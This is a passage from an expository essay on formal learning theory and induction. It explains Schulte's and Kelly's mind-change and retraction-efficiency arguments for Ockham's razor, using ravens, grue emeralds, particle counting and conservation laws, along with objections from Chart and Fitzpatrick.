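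But the bold method gives up its answer only once, no matter when the white raven appears. Learning theorists call giving up an answer a *mind change* or a *retraction*. Schulte (2001), in *The Logic of Reliable and Efficient Inquiry*, admits that the people who follow rules, not the rules themselves, have minds to change, but finds no other phrase as brief. Many learning theorists think an inquirer should seek both truth and few mind changes, and this second aim does restrict what a method may conjecture in the short run.

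### One change or two

A method changes its mind when it has given an answer and then, after the next observation, gives a different one or goes back to "no opinion yet". Moving from "no opinion yet" to an answer doesn't count. A method succeeds with at most *n* mind changes if it converges to the truth in every possible world and changes its mind no more than *n* times in any of them. The aim is to find a method that succeeds with the smallest possible *n*.

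The requirement to converge rules out the sceptical method. This method never goes beyond the data, so it never has to retract anything, but if all ravens are black, it never reaches that conclusion.

On the raven question, no convergent method can guarantee fewer than one change of mind. If only black ravens appear, the method must eventually conjecture that all ravens are black, and it must change its answer if a white raven then appears. The bold method never needs more than one change, so it achieves the best possible bound. A method that starts with "some raven is white" may need two changes. It must eventually switch to "all ravens are black" if black ravens keep appearing, then switch back if a white one appears. A method that answers "some raven is white" through a million black ravens can still converge, but it doesn't minimize changes of mind.

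The emerald riddle works the same way. The natural rule is to conjecture "all green" until a blue emerald appears, so the conjecture changes at most once.

A rule might respond to one green emerald with grue(3), the conjecture that the third emerald will be the first blue one. If the second and third emeralds are also green, grue(3) is false and the rule has to give it up. If green emeralds keep coming, the rule must eventually conjecture that all emeralds are green, or it would not converge in the world where they are. A blue emerald may appear right after that, requiring a second change. The same can happen to any convergent rule that conjectures a grue hypothesis while every emerald so far has been green.

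A record of past answers cannot expose a failure to converge, but it is more useful to an auditor checking for unnecessary changes of mind. If a forecaster conjectures grue(3) even once after a green emerald, its method either fails to converge in some world or may need two changes of mind where one would have been enough.

### Why the worst case

One could also compare methods world by world, and reject a method if another convergent method never requires more changes of mind and sometimes requires fewer. *Means-Ends Epistemology* shows that this standard is too strict, using computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's hypothesis that some computer program matches human intelligence. Suppose researchers who accept the hypothesis test one program after another, and every program fails. By this standard, it is better to test one more program before giving up, because doing so avoids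 a change of mind if that program succeeds and adds none if it fails.

The same reasoning applies after every failure, so the researchers never give up, and if there is no such program, they never reach the truth. In general, a convergent method can meet this standard only where the data are sure to settle the question, and then it can wait until they do. A worst-case bound doesn't have this effect, since testing one more program before giving up doesn't lower the largest number of changes the researchers may need.

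### Ranking answers by elimination

Ravens and emeralds have something in common that can be described without mentioning birds or colours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a procedure that gives each possible answer a *simplicity rank*:

1. Give rank 0 to every answer that some finite body of data could prove, and remove these answers from the list.
2. Pretend that the remaining answers are the only ones possible. Give rank 1 to every answer that some data could now prove, and remove these too.
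3. Go on in this way with ranks 2, 3 and so on, until the list is empty or nothing more can go.

Answers with higher ranks count as simpler.

On the raven question, a white raven would prove "some raven is white", so this answer gets rank 0. The only remaining answer, "all ravens are black", gets rank 1, because the data don't have to exclude anything else. With emeralds, *t* − 1 green emeralds followed by a blue one prove grue(*t*), so every grue hypothesis gets rank 0, and "all green" gets rank 1.

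If the colour can change at most twice, the procedure has one more stage. A sequence that goes from green to blue and back to green gets rank 0, because no more changes can follow. A sequence with one change gets rank 1, and "all green" gets rank 2.

The ranks depend only on which data are compatible with which answers, so they don't change if we describe emeralds with the word "grue".

### The two theorems

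By the first theorem, some convergent method for a question needs at most *n* mind changes if and only if the elimination has emptied the list by stage *n*, counting the first stage as stage 0. The smallest such *n* is 1 for ravens and emeralds, and 2 if the colour may change twice.

To stay within the bound, a method can wait until one remaining answer ranks above all the others, conjecture it, and keep it until the data refute it. Every answer still possible then has a lower rank. Each change therefore lowers the conjecture's rank by at least one, which can happen at most *n* times.

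An adversary who chooses the data can prevent any method from doing better. The adversary shows data that fit an answer of rank *n* until the method conjectures it. Because this answer survived the earlier stages, the data can't have excluded every other answer of rank *n* − 1 or more. The adversary switches to data that fit one of those, waits for the method to follow, and continues down to rank 0, which forces at least *n* changes of mind.

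The second theorem describes the methods that need as few changes as possible. It is known as an *Ockham theorem*, after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham and his advice to prefer simple explanations. A convergent method is optimal if and only if it meets two conditions:

- Whenever it gives an answer, that answer is the uniquely simplest one compatible with the data.
- It gives up an answer only when the data refute it.

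A method that conjectures anything other than the simplest answer makes an unnecessary change of mind, because the adversary can force it to switch to the simplest answer first and then move down through all the ranks.

The word "uniquely" matters when there is a tie. Suppose researchers want to know which of several variables directly cause which others, and two causal diagrams explain the observed correlations with the same small number of links. An optimal method must then give no answer, or conjecture only that one of the two diagrams is right. If it picked one and the other turned out to be right, it would have to change its mind when it could have avoided doing so.

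The elimination procedure can undercount the changes of mind a question requires when one answer is true in several worlds. An example is the claim "the first raven is black and some later raven is white". A black raven followed by a white one proves it, and a white first raven proves its denial, so both answers get rank 0, which implies that a method need not risk a change. But if all ravens are black, the denial is true and no data ever prove it, so a convergent method must risk one. Schulte's more general theorem handles such cases, in effect by eliminating worlds instead of answers. Stage 0 removes every world in which the data eventually prove the correct answer. Only the world where all ravens are black remains, and stage 1 removes it, so the question requires one change.

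### A bound for every later state

Limiting the total number of changes of mind still allows some unfounded conjectures. Suppose physicists know that at most two undiscovered kinds of particle exist and want to know how many there are. "None" has rank 2, "one" has rank 1 and "two" has rank 0, so the question requires up to two changes.

Suppose a laboratory begins with no opinion, detects one new kind of particle on the first day, and announces that there are two. If no second kind turns up, it must eventually change its answer to "one", and if a second kind then appears, it must return to "two". It would then have changed its mind twice, which is within the limit for the whole question. But after the first kind appeared, one change would have been enough to cover every remaining possibility.

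Luo and Schulte, in *Mind Change Efficient Learning*, therefore require a learner to minimize mind changes both over the whole question and over the part still open after any evidence. The laboratory's announcement violates the second requirement. The Ockham theorem needs that requirement because the laboratory stays within the overall limit on mind changes without conjecturing the simplest answer.

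### A million emeralds and no opinion

If every emerald observed so far is green, an optimal method must either conjecture that all emeralds are green or make no conjecture. It can wait through a trillion emeralds, provided that it eventually makes the conjecture if they stay green. Schulte writes that minimizing mind changes determines "the what of inductive generalizations, but not the when".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy overstates the result when it concludes that a unique method achieves convergence with stable belief. By its own theorem, a method can wait any finite time before making a prediction and still be optimal. The theorem therefore answers only part of the short-run objection. It rules out an optimal method that predicts a blue emerald after a million green ones, but not one that still predicts nothing at that point.

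Schulte rules out such waiting by adding a third aim, fast convergence. A convergent method meets this aim if no other convergent method settles on the truth at least as early in every world and earlier in some. This is the dominance principle again. A method that outputs no conjecture for the first million green emeralds could output "all green" during that time instead. It would then settle earlier if all emeralds are green, and no later if one of them is blue.

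Schulte proves that the methods that meet this standard are exactly those that always take their current conjecture seriously, meaning that at every moment there is some world, compatible with the data, in which the method has already settled on the truth. A rival that settles earlier in one world must at some point give a different answer from such a method, and it then settles later in the world where the first method had already settled.

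Speed isn't enough by itself either. A rule that conjectures grue(1,000,001) until the data refute it is as fast as possible, because in one world that conjecture is true from the start. Here is how four ways of responding to green emeralds do on each aim:

| Response to green emeralds | Converges in every world | At most one change | No needless delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| "All green" from the start | Yes | Yes | Yes |
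| No opinion for a million, then "all green" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Grue(1,000,001) until refuted, then "all green" | Yes | No | Yes |
| No opinion until a blue emerald appears | No | Yes | No |

Schulte, who credits Kelly with part of the result, proves that only the natural rule satisfies all three aims. The aims therefore determine what to conjecture in this riddle after every possible observation.

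The drawback of the speed standard is that it counts every delay as a fault. It requires a conjecture about all emeralds before anyone has looked at the first one. Most people would want to see at least a few emeralds, but would think a million too many. The speed standard allows no wait and the other standard allows a wait of any length, so neither can be used to distinguish a sensible wait from an absurd one.

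### When speed and stability conflict

In the original riddle the same rule is both fast and stable, but other questions force a choice between speed and stability. Suppose the only possibilities are that all emeralds are green or that they are grue(100). Anyone who waits for emerald 100 will know the answer and never have to change it. Conjecturing one of the two at once means being right sooner if the conjecture is true, but perhaps having to take it back. Schulte finds waiting attractive if the decisive observation is a week away and less so if it is twenty years away. He thinks inquirers must find their own balance when the aims conflict.

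Suppose next that the first blue emerald may be any one up to number 100. Waiting still avoids all changes. Among the rules that never delay, two need at most one change. One is the natural rule, and the other conjectures grue(100) for as long as the data allow. A rule that starts with grue(99) may need two changes, because a green emerald at position 99 refutes it and leaves both "all green" and grue(100) possible.

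The advice therefore depends on whether the change of colour has a last possible date. If that date is emerald number one trillion, stability requires withholding an opinion until a blue emerald appears or the trillionth has been examined, and a rule that puts speed first may choose either "all green" or grue(1,000,000,000,000). If there is no last date, only "all green" is allowed. Nobody will ever examine a trillion emeralds, so what we may conjecture after the first hundred depends on a difference that nobody will ever observe. A defence of short-run conduct should not be so sensitive to what happens so late in the sequence.

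### Conservation laws

The theory also applies to less artificial questions, such as which reactions among particles are possible. Particle physicists use conservation laws to rule reactions out. Each law assigns a number to each kind of particle, such as its electric charge, and requires the total to be the same before and after every reaction.

Schulte's method conjectures laws that permit all the reactions observed so far and forbid as many others as possible. If a forbidden reaction then occurs, the method weakens its laws. Among *n* kinds of particle there can be at most *n* independent laws, meaning laws that don't follow from one another. Each forbidden reaction that occurs eliminates at least one of them, so the method changes its mind at most *n* times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts *n* at around 200 and reports that no other method minimizes mind changes on this question.

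For the reactions known so far, the method's laws make exactly the same predictions as the laws physicists use, which are conservation of charge, baryon number, muon number, tau number and lepton number. Physicists chose their laws to fit much the same evidence, so this agreement is not a new prediction. Still, it suggests that the preference for laws that forbid as much as possible was not just a matter of taste.

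Simplicity in this sense doesn't always mean positing fewer things. The question of whether a certain detectable particle exists has the same structure as the raven question, and the optimal answer is "no" until physicists detect it. But sometimes laws can forbid all the unobserved reactions only if some particles have escaped detection. *Means-Ends Epistemology* points out that the same aims may then require physicists to posit hidden particles. When Schulte applied an extended version of the method to the known reactions, it rediscovered the electron antineutrino.

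The bound of 200 limits how many times physicists may have to revise their laws, but not when. All 200 surprises could come in the next ten years, or the last one could come more than a million years from now.

### Questions with no finite bound

For some questions, no convergent method can guarantee a limit on how many times it changes its answer. On the swan question, an adversary can keep switching colours until the method has changed its answer any given number of times, then stay with one colour. No data ever prove either answer, so the elimination procedure can't begin. Every convergent method has the same worst case, so trying to minimize it doesn't help us choose between methods.

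The same is true of Reichenbach's original problem, since no run of tosses proves or refutes a limiting frequency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges a similar limitation for claims about chance, because even a million tails are logically compatible with a 90 percent chance of heads. Counting mind changes therefore helps with ravens, emeralds and conservation laws, but it doesn't answer Carnap's question of how to choose among convergent rules for estimating frequencies.

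Some questions fall between these cases, with no fixed limit but still more manageable than the swans. Kelly invented one called *Hypergrue*. If the colour of the emeralds first changes at number *t*, it may change up to *t* more times after that. Because *t* can be any number, nobody can announce a limit at the start. But someone who conjectures "all green" can promise to announce one at the first change of colour. If the first blue emerald is number 50, at most 50 further changes are possible.

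Mathematicians describe such promises with *ordinal numbers*, which extend the whole numbers to infinite values. The first infinite ordinal, written ω, stands for the promise to name a finite limit at the first change of mind. With a larger ordinal, the learner can put off naming a limit for longer.

The elimination procedure can continue in the same way. In Hypergrue, it eliminates "all green" only at stage ω, after every other answer, because sequences of any finite rank can begin with any number of green emeralds. Luo and Schulte prove a theorem of this kind for learning languages, and show that their optimal learners always conjecture an answer of the highest rank still possible. For Hypergrue, this is again "all green" until a blue emerald appears. The advice that follows from this aim is the same as in the simple riddle, but it includes no number that an impatient inquirer could use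 for planning.

### Chart's riddle

The philosopher David Chart replied to Schulte with a version of the riddle in which the optimal conjecture, after a series of green emeralds, is that all emeralds are grue. His version uses predicates for emeralds that are green at first, then blue for a while, then green forever. Schulte writes these predicates as "gruegr" in *What To Believe and What To Take Seriously*.

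Such a riddle is easy to build. Let there be three kinds of possibility:

- All emeralds are green.
- The emeralds are grue(100), so that every emerald from number 100 on is blue.
- The emeralds turn blue at number 100 and back to green at some later number, which may be any number at all.

A green emerald at position 100 would prove the first possibility, and a return to green would prove one of the third kind. No data could prove grue(100), because the emeralds could still turn green again. Grue(100) therefore has rank 1, and every other possibility has rank 0. After ten green emeralds, minimizing mind changes allows only the conjecture that the emeralds are grue(100).

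Someone who conjectures "all green" instead may have to change their mind twice. A blue emerald at position 100 refutes the conjecture. If more blue ones follow, the person must eventually accept grue(100), which a later green emerald could then refute.

Chart concluded that this kind of analysis does not solve Goodman's problem. Schulte accepts the example but takes it instead as proof that his theory has no bias in favour of green. Traditional theories concern the relation between evidence and a hypothesis, but he thinks which hypothesis is best also depends on the alternatives. His theory recommends a conjecture given a list of alternatives, but it does not determine which alternatives belong on the list. He chose those in his own riddle because Goodman had discussed them, not because he considered them simpler or more plausible.

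This is a fair account of what the theory does, but it is a large concession. If we add grue hypotheses for all the other dates to the riddle above, along with every later return to green, "all green" gets rank 2 and becomes the best conjecture again, even though the ten green emeralds are the same in both cases. Someone can no longer defend a strange conjecture by choosing a strange method, but may still be able to defend it by choosing a strange list of alternatives. Schulte mentions several philosophers, including Popper and Thomas Kuhn, who have tried to say which hypotheses deserve to be taken seriously, but he leaves the question open.

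In practice, a list of possibilities is harder to manipulate than a method, because other people can ask why something was left out. An ornithologist who claimed that a white raven could appear only after the hundredth bird would have to explain how she knew. But her explanation would presumably rely on earlier inductions, and Reichenbach wanted a defence that didn't need any.

### Why a change of mind should count as a cost

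All these results assume that changing one's mind should be avoided, and Schulte offers several reasons for avoiding it. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates says that true opinions are of little value while they are liable to run away, and that they become knowledge only when something ties them down. Kuhn argued that scientists keep a troubled theory partly because replacing it means retraining people and rebuilding equipment. Researchers may also be embarrassed to dismiss their own earlier work.

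Kuhn's reason is the most concrete, but a simple count of changes doesn't capture it very well. Giving up a theory is more disruptive when people have built more on it. Five changes in the first week of a project may disrupt almost nothing, while one change after a century could make a whole industry's machines useless. Yet the single late change is better by a simple count, and the bold method can make such a change.

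The focus on the worst case can also be questioned. If the emeralds really are grue(3), the person who conjectured grue(3) after the first one never has to change conjecture, but someone following the natural rule does. Someone who thought grue(3) very likely could reasonably accept the risk of a second change. *Means-Ends Epistemology* replies that a rule that is also fast doesn't sacrifice its best case, because at every stage there is some world in which it has already settled on its final conjecture. This shows that a cautious rule can still succeed early, but not that caution is right for someone with good information about the odds.

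Finally, the standard counts all changes of mind equally. When a white raven appears and the ornithologist gives up "all ravens are black", she replaces a false belief with a true one. Because the standard compares only methods that eventually reach the truth, it doesn't favour keeping the false belief. But this correction counts against her as much as abandoning a true belief for a false one would. Konstantin Genin and Kelly proposed counting only changes from a true belief to a false one.

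## Simplicity and the straightest route to the truth

Before Kelly and Genin proposed counting only those changes, Kelly had found a way to compare methods on questions where no limit on mind changes is possible. His usual example is a machine that emits particles at irregular intervals. Physicists want to know how many it will emit in total. They know the number is finite, but not when the last particle will appear. No data ever prove an answer such as "two", because a third particle may always appear. As with the swans, the procedure that ranks answers by elimination therefore can't begin.

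In *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation* (2005), Kelly argues that Ockham's razor helps inquirers in the way that directions can help a lost driver. He imagines a resident of a small town who sends every lost driver to the same highway entrance, without knowing where any of them live. A driver who ignores this advice ends up on a mountain track, turns round, passes the resident again and takes the highway after all. The entrance may lie in the opposite direction from the driver's home, so the advice doesn't point to the destination, but following it saves a U-turn.

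### Forcing retractions

Kelly and Mayo-Wilson, in *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods*, replace the particles with *effects*, which are phenomena that may take arbitrarily long to appear but stay on record once they do. In curve fitting, one effect appears when the data rule out every straight line, and another when they rule out every parabola. Even a large sample from a very flat parabola can look like a straight line, so no fixed sample size guarantees that these effects will have appeared. When physicists look for conservation laws, an effect is a reaction that violates one of the laws.

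Suppose a physicist has to say how many effects will ever appear, and an adversary, whom Kelly calls Nature, controls when they do. If she follows Ockham's razor, she either answers with the number seen so far or gives no answer. The adversary shows nothing until she answers "none". She must eventually give this answer, because otherwise she would never reach the truth if no effect appeared. The adversary then shows one effect and waits for "one", shows another and waits for "two", and shows a third and waits for "three". By then she has made three retractions, giving up "none", "one" and "two" in turn.

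A second physicist starts with the answer "three". The adversary again shows nothing, so she must eventually switch to "none". The adversary can then force the same three retractions on her, for a total of four. She ends with "three", the correct answer she started with.

Someone can do worse by starting with the truth. If she had held on to "three" no matter how long she went without seeing an effect, she would have had no guarantee of reaching the truth if there were no effects.

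The argument doesn't require Nature to be malicious. It proves that for every convergent method there is a possible sequence of data that causes these retractions. If the second physicist simply reports the number of effects seen so far once she has given up "three", the worst cases compare as follows:

| Effects that ever appear | Most retractions if she always reports the number seen | Most retractions if she starts with "three" |
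|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 11 |

### Worst cases, level by level

The usual ways of comparing methods don't favour either physicist. If three effects appear in quick succession, the one who started with "three" never retracts, while her colleague may retract three times, so neither does at least as well as the other in every world. Their overall worst cases are also the same, because the number of effects, and so the number of retractions, has no limit.

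Kelly and Mayo-Wilson therefore compare worst cases within each level of complexity, as in the rows of the table. A world's level is the largest number of times the correct answer could change as its effects come in. When the question is how many effects there will be, the level is the number still to come. Computer scientists compare programs similarly. Sorting a longer list takes longer, so no program has a finite worst-case running time over all lists, but each has one for lists of a given length.

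A method is *efficient* if it converges and its worst case at every level is no worse than that of any convergent rival that has given the same answers so far. It is *beaten* if some such rival has a better worst case at every level. By the *Ockham efficiency theorem*, a convergent method that never gives a refuted answer is always efficient if and only if it gives only the uniquely simplest answer and keeps that answer for as long as it remains the uniquely simplest. These two conditions are much the same as those in the earlier Ockham theorem. Any method that violates either condition is beaten at some point. The theorem assumes that each theory predicts exactly one set of effects, and it excludes certain questions on which some series of surprises must end sooner than others. It applies to counting effects and to finding the degree of a polynomial.

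Like Luo and Schulte's standard, this one applies afresh after any evidence, so avoiding a retraction earlier doesn't excuse risking an unnecessary one now. Suppose a physicist has answered "none", sleeps through the first effect and wakes up for the second. She can go straight to "two", which saves a retraction. Kelly argues that this doesn't entitle her to guess "three", just as no efficiency expert would accept waste because employees had saved money earlier. If she does guess "three", the adversary can make her retract once more than necessary after that point.

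As before, an efficient method doesn't choose between equally simple answers. If the machine emits two kinds of particle and the physicist hears one rattling inside, she has to wait until it comes out to count it as either kind.

### Which costs to count

Counting retractions gives a physicist a reason not to stray from Ockham's razor, but it doesn't give her a reason to return to it after she has strayed. Suppose she has answered "one" before any effect has appeared. If she switches to "none" now, she retracts immediately. If she waits, the adversary can force the same retraction later, so the total is the same.

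Kelly and Mayo-Wilson therefore also consider when retractions occur, and prefer earlier ones. They admit that economists usually treat later losses as smaller, which suggests preferring later retractions. Their reason is that a true belief isn't knowledge if true information could force someone to give it up. When timing is included, the physicist has to return immediately to the simplest answer or to no answer.

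Errors are less useful for comparing methods. If no further effects appear, a physicist who follows Ockham's razor never gives a false answer, while one who violates it gives one in at least one such world. But if even one more effect is still to come, every convergent method can make any number of errors, because the adversary can wait for the physicist to answer "none" and repeat it a million times before showing the effect. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson show that errors can be added to the other criteria without changing the theorem, provided one method counts as better than another only if it is at least as good on every criterion.

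Kelly argues against philosophers who regard retractions as a practical nuisance, irrelevant to knowledge. He says they already care about the difference between one mind change and more, because they care about verifiability. Someone investigating a verifiable claim can start with "no", switch to "yes" if proof arrives, and never need a second change. Kelly extends this argument one change at a time to any number of changes. The extension is less convincing, because the difference between one change and two may matter more than that between 99 and 100.

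None of these costs penalizes silence either. Kelly accepts this, writing that "when you make the leap is up to you".

### Choosing answers at random

In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always chooses rock loses every round to an opponent who has noticed, while someone who chooses at random loses only about a third of the rounds. But Kelly and Mayo-Wilson proved that when we model Nature as a hostile opponent, a physicist who randomizes can't do better than one who follows Ockham's razor without randomizing.

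Suppose her method gives each answer with some probability. To converge, it must give the correct answer with a probability that approaches 1. The adversary shows nothing until the probability of "none" is above 99 percent, then shows one effect and waits until the probability of "one" is above 99 percent. By then the probability of "none" is below 1 percent, so it has fallen by more than 98 percentage points. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson add up such falls and call the total *retractions in chance*. With three effects, the total is more than 2.94, and the adversary can bring it as close to 3 as they like by waiting for higher probabilities. The average number of retractions is at least as high as this total.

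Randomizing helps in rock-paper-scissors because the opponent can't predict the next move. But a convergent method must eventually give the correct answer almost every time, so it has to become predictable.

Randomizing can also do harm. Suppose a physicist tosses a coin at each stage to choose between the simplest answer and no answer. At each stage after the first, she has a one in four chance of dropping an answer she has just given. Over 100 tosses, she makes about 25 retractions on average, even if no effect appears.

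### Going round in circles

The efficiency theorem still counts welcome retractions along with *regressive* ones, which replace a true belief with a false one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an ornithologist who starts with "some raven is white" and has to change her mind twice. If a white raven appears, her first answer was true, so her first change of mind was regressive. She has also returned to an answer she had rejected, which Kelly, Genin and Lin call a *cycle* of opinion in *Realism, rhetoric, and reliability* (2016).

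Anyone who uses a convergent method and gives up a true answer for a false one must eventually return to the true answer, which completes a cycle. Conversely, suppose someone goes from answer A to answer B and back to A while the data still allow A. The change from A to B was regressive in any world where A is true. So anyone who never gives a refuted answer must avoid cycles to avoid regressive changes in every world.

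To say which answers risk a cycle, Genin and Kelly use an order of simplicity that doesn't involve counting:

> *H*₁ < *H*₂ if any data compatible with *H*₁ are also compatible with *H*₂.

*H*₁ < *H*₂ means that if *H*₁ is true, no data will ever refute *H*₂. In *Theory Choice, Theory Change, and Inductive Truth-Conduciveness*, Genin and Kelly call *H*₁ simpler than *H*₂ if *H*₁ < *H*₂ and the two can't both be true. For example, "all ravens are black" < "some raven is white", because a white raven may follow any number of black ones. The reverse is false, because a white raven would refute the first claim. Similarly, if a causal diagram *D*₂ adds links to *D*₁, then *D*₁ < *D*₂.

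The simpler answer is lower in this order but has the higher rank in the ranking by elimination. For example, "all ravens are black" has rank 1 and "some raven is white" has rank 0. One sentence in the Stanford Encyclopedia appears to reverse this, giving *H*₁ the lower rank if *H*₁ < *H*₂ but not *H*₂ < *H*₁. The entry's own ranks for the ravens show that *H*₁ should have the higher rank, as do its ranks for causal diagrams, which count the links each diagram leaves out.

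Genin and Kelly proved that a convergent method that avoids cycles never conjectures an answer while the data are compatible with a simpler one in this order. Suppose someone conjectures *H* although a simpler answer *A* is still possible. If *A* is true, she must eventually switch to *A*. Since *A* < *H*, the data at that point are also compatible with *H*. If *H* is true, she must eventually return to it, completing a cycle. The physicist who started with "three" can go through such a cycle if the adversary waits for her to say "none" and then shows three effects.

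### What avoiding cycles allows

Cycles are a more serious fault than retractions in general, but avoiding cycles restricts conjectures less. If emeralds are either all green or grue(*t*) for some *t*, "all green" is not simpler than grue(3) in the new order, because three green emeralds are compatible with "all green" and refute grue(3). Someone can therefore predict before each of the first million emeralds that it will be the first blue one, and settle on "all green" if none is. She never returns to a rejected answer and never gives up a true one. If the first blue emerald is number 500, she predicts it correctly and keeps that conjecture.

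Unlike minimizing mind changes, avoiding cycles does not rule out this behaviour, so the new standard doesn't solve the short-run problem for the emeralds. It does restrict what she may do once she has conjectured "all green". If she switches to grue(2,000,000) and the emeralds stay green, she must eventually return to "all green", completing a cycle. Following Ockham's razor is necessary for avoiding cycles, but it isn't sufficient, because both of these conjectures satisfied the razor when she made them.

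The new standard is also more lenient about ties. If the physicist guesses wrongly which kind of particle is rattling in the machine, the particle refutes her guess when it comes out. She has made a *reversal*, replacing a conclusion with one that contradicts it, but not a cycle, because she never has to return to her original guess. *Realism, rhetoric, and reliability* shows that minimizing reversals requires waiting for the data to break ties among the simplest hypotheses.

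On the swan question, nobody can avoid cycles, because an adversary who keeps switching colours can force the ornithologist back to an answer she gave up. She can avoid them if she instead has to say exactly how many exceptions there are. She can conjecture that the colour seen less often so far will not appear again, and treat black as the exception when the numbers are equal. After 50 black swans and 100 white ones, she conjectures that exactly 50 swans are black. She gives this up only when another black swan refutes it, so she never returns to it.

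*Realism, rhetoric, and reliability* credits Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets with showing that every question a convergent method can answer has a more detailed version that some convergent method can answer without cycles. This makes the standard widely usable, but it also means that more detailed answers can make a cycle disappear even though the ornithologist's opinion about which colour is the exception may still go back and forth any number of times.

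### A less hostile Nature

The worst-case number of retractions matters less to someone who knows how likely each outcome is. Fitzpatrick (2013), in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, points out that Kelly makes no claim about the expected number. Suppose nine in ten machines of one type emit three particles within an hour and then stop, and the rest emit none. A physicist who knows this can start with the answer "three" and switch to "none" if an hour passes without a particle. She makes 0.1 retractions on average, while a colleague who always reports the number seen so far makes 2.7. The colleague could avoid all retractions by waiting an hour before reporting, but would have no answer until then.

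Kelly and Mayo-Wilson reject defences of Ockham's razor that start by giving simple theories better odds. They call such defences circular, because someone who gave complex theories better odds could defend the opposite advice in the same way. The odds for the machines come from experience with other machines, so they aren't arbitrary, but applying them to a new machine already requires induction. A defence of induction from scratch therefore can't use them. Kelly's advice may still be too cautious for a working physicist, who can use such odds.

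### Choosing the question

Simplicity in Kelly's sense also depends on the question, because an effect counts only if it changes the correct answer. Kelly sees this as an advantage, since a method that solves one problem efficiently may solve another inefficiently. If researchers test a refutable law against its denial, for example, the law is the simplest answer until the data refute it. Statisticians likewise treat such a law as the null hypothesis, the claim that researchers keep unless the data count against it.

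But this treatment of laws can lead to contradictions. Suppose that emeralds may come in any sequence of green and blue, and that the first ten are green. Someone who asks whether all emeralds are green should answer "yes", as with the ravens. Someone who asks whether the emeralds are grue(100) should also answer "yes", for the same reason. These answers can't both be true. If someone asks both questions at once, the possible answers are "all green", "grue(100)" and "neither". The first two are equally simple, so she must withhold judgment at least until the hundredth emerald, unless a blue one appears earlier.

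In Chart's riddle, the best conjecture changed because the list of possible worlds changed. Here the possible worlds and the data stay the same, and only the question changes. Kelly takes the question as given and asks how best to answer it, which is reasonable if a physicist has been asked to count particles. But someone who wants to know the colour of the hundredth emerald can get "green", "blue" or no answer, depending on which question she asks.

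### Trusting the simplest theory

Fitzpatrick's main objection is that efficiency gives us no reason to trust a theory's predictions now. Engineers rely on aerodynamics to decide whether an aircraft is safe. With Goodman's trick, we can construct a rival theory that fits every flight so far but predicts that approved aircraft will start crashing tomorrow. Kelly thinks scientists need Ockham's razor to choose between theories like these. But a passenger flying tomorrow wants to know whether her plane will stay up, and knowing that the standard theory avoids a needless retraction doesn't help her. Fitzpatrick argues that, as far as efficiency is concerned, we might as well choose at random among the theories that fit the data.

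Salmon had made a similar objection to Popper in 1981. Popper preferred theories that had survived severe tests, but he held that this record showed only how well they had done in the past. Salmon replied that people build bridges and prescribe medicines on the assumption that such theories will continue to work.

Kelly argues that an efficient inquirer should believe the simplest theory and not merely try it out, because an inquirer who hesitates arrives at a true belief later than necessary, or never does if they never believe any theory. *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge* (2026) builds on this idea in its account of inductive reasons, which allows an agent to believe a claim only as part of a method that minimizes mind changes. Fitzpatrick accepts that Kelly's reason for belief is connected with truth, but objects that it concerns where the inquirer will end up, not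 whether the theory's next prediction will be correct.

He then considers two replies that Kelly could make. One is that nobody has found anything better, since every attempt to show that evidence makes a theory probable has failed to answer Hume. Fitzpatrick agrees that these attempts have failed, but he thinks a justification of scientific method is inadequate if it gives us no confidence in any prediction, much as a reply to scepticism about the external world would be inadequate if it gave us no reason to believe that we have hands.

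The other reply is that an efficient method might produce degrees of belief, from which the passenger would know how confident to be. Fitzpatrick answers that if the only reason to adopt these degrees is that they lead efficiently to the truth in the long run, they still provide no reason to expect a safe flight tomorrow.

He allows an exception when background knowledge limits the possible theories so strictly that the data soon refute all but one. We can then trust the predictions of the theory that remains, but he thinks scientists are rarely in this position. He also mentions Elliott Sober's view that scientists who appear to rely on simplicity are often relying on local background knowledge. If so, the passenger's confidence may have a better basis than Ockham's razor, but the efficiency argument doesn't supply it.

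Fitzpatrick's objection does not refute the theorem, and Kelly himself denies that simplicity indicates the truth. Carnap had asked for a way to choose among convergent methods, and the theorem helps with that, but the passenger has to act before she knows whether her method has converged.

This problem remains when the aim is correct predictions rather than true theories. *An Order-Theoretic Characterization of Consistent Inductive Inference* (2026) studies methods that eventually stop making prediction errors. Whenever this is possible, a suitable preference order over finite bodies of evidence is enough to achieve it. The order need not rank simpler theories higher or minimize revisions, and there is again no deadline by which the errors must stop.

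How much this matters depends on how far wrong the simplest theory can be. Kelly describes using a statistical method, the Bayesian information criterion, to determine which of two averages differ from zero. Their true values are 0.05 and 0.005. The method selects "neither" after about 200 measurements, "one of them" after about 30,000, and "both" only after millions. The answers go from simplest to most complex, as Ockham's razor requires. The first answer is false, and the method keeps selecting it for tens of thousands of measurements, but someone who uses it to predict the averages is never off by more than 0.05. If standard aerodynamics failed tomorrow, the error would be far larger, but counting retractions ignores that difference.

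## Random data, prior probabilities and the missing deadline

No run of tosses refutes a claim about a coin's chance of landing heads, so statisticians ask instead how likely a method is to give the correct answer. To calculate this, they usually assume that the tosses are independent and that each has the same chance *p* of landing heads. Hume would ask what justifies assuming this about future tosses. But if we grant it, we can set a deadline for some questions, which Reichenbach's argument did not let us do.

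### Convergence in chance

In 1878 Peirce considered drawing balls at random, with replacement, from an urn with an unknown proportion of white balls. Lin (2024), in *Convergence to the Truth*, reports that Peirce judged methods for estimating this proportion by what statisticians now call *consistency*. A method is consistent if, for any margin of error and any probability below 1, its estimate has at least that probability of falling within that margin of the truth once the sample is large enough. Frequentist statisticians generally treat consistency as the minimum requirement for a method.

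For yes-or-no questions, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term *identification in chance* to mean that a method's chance of giving the correct answer approaches 100 percent as the sample grows, whatever the value of *p*.

The straight rule is consistent, and here it also has a deadline. After 10,000 tosses, its estimate lies within 0.01 of *p* with a probability of at least 95 percent, and this guarantee is uniform because it holds whatever *p* is. This is a reason to prefer the straight rule to the rule that inverts frequencies for the first million tosses, which is also consistent but has no such guarantee at 10,000 tosses.

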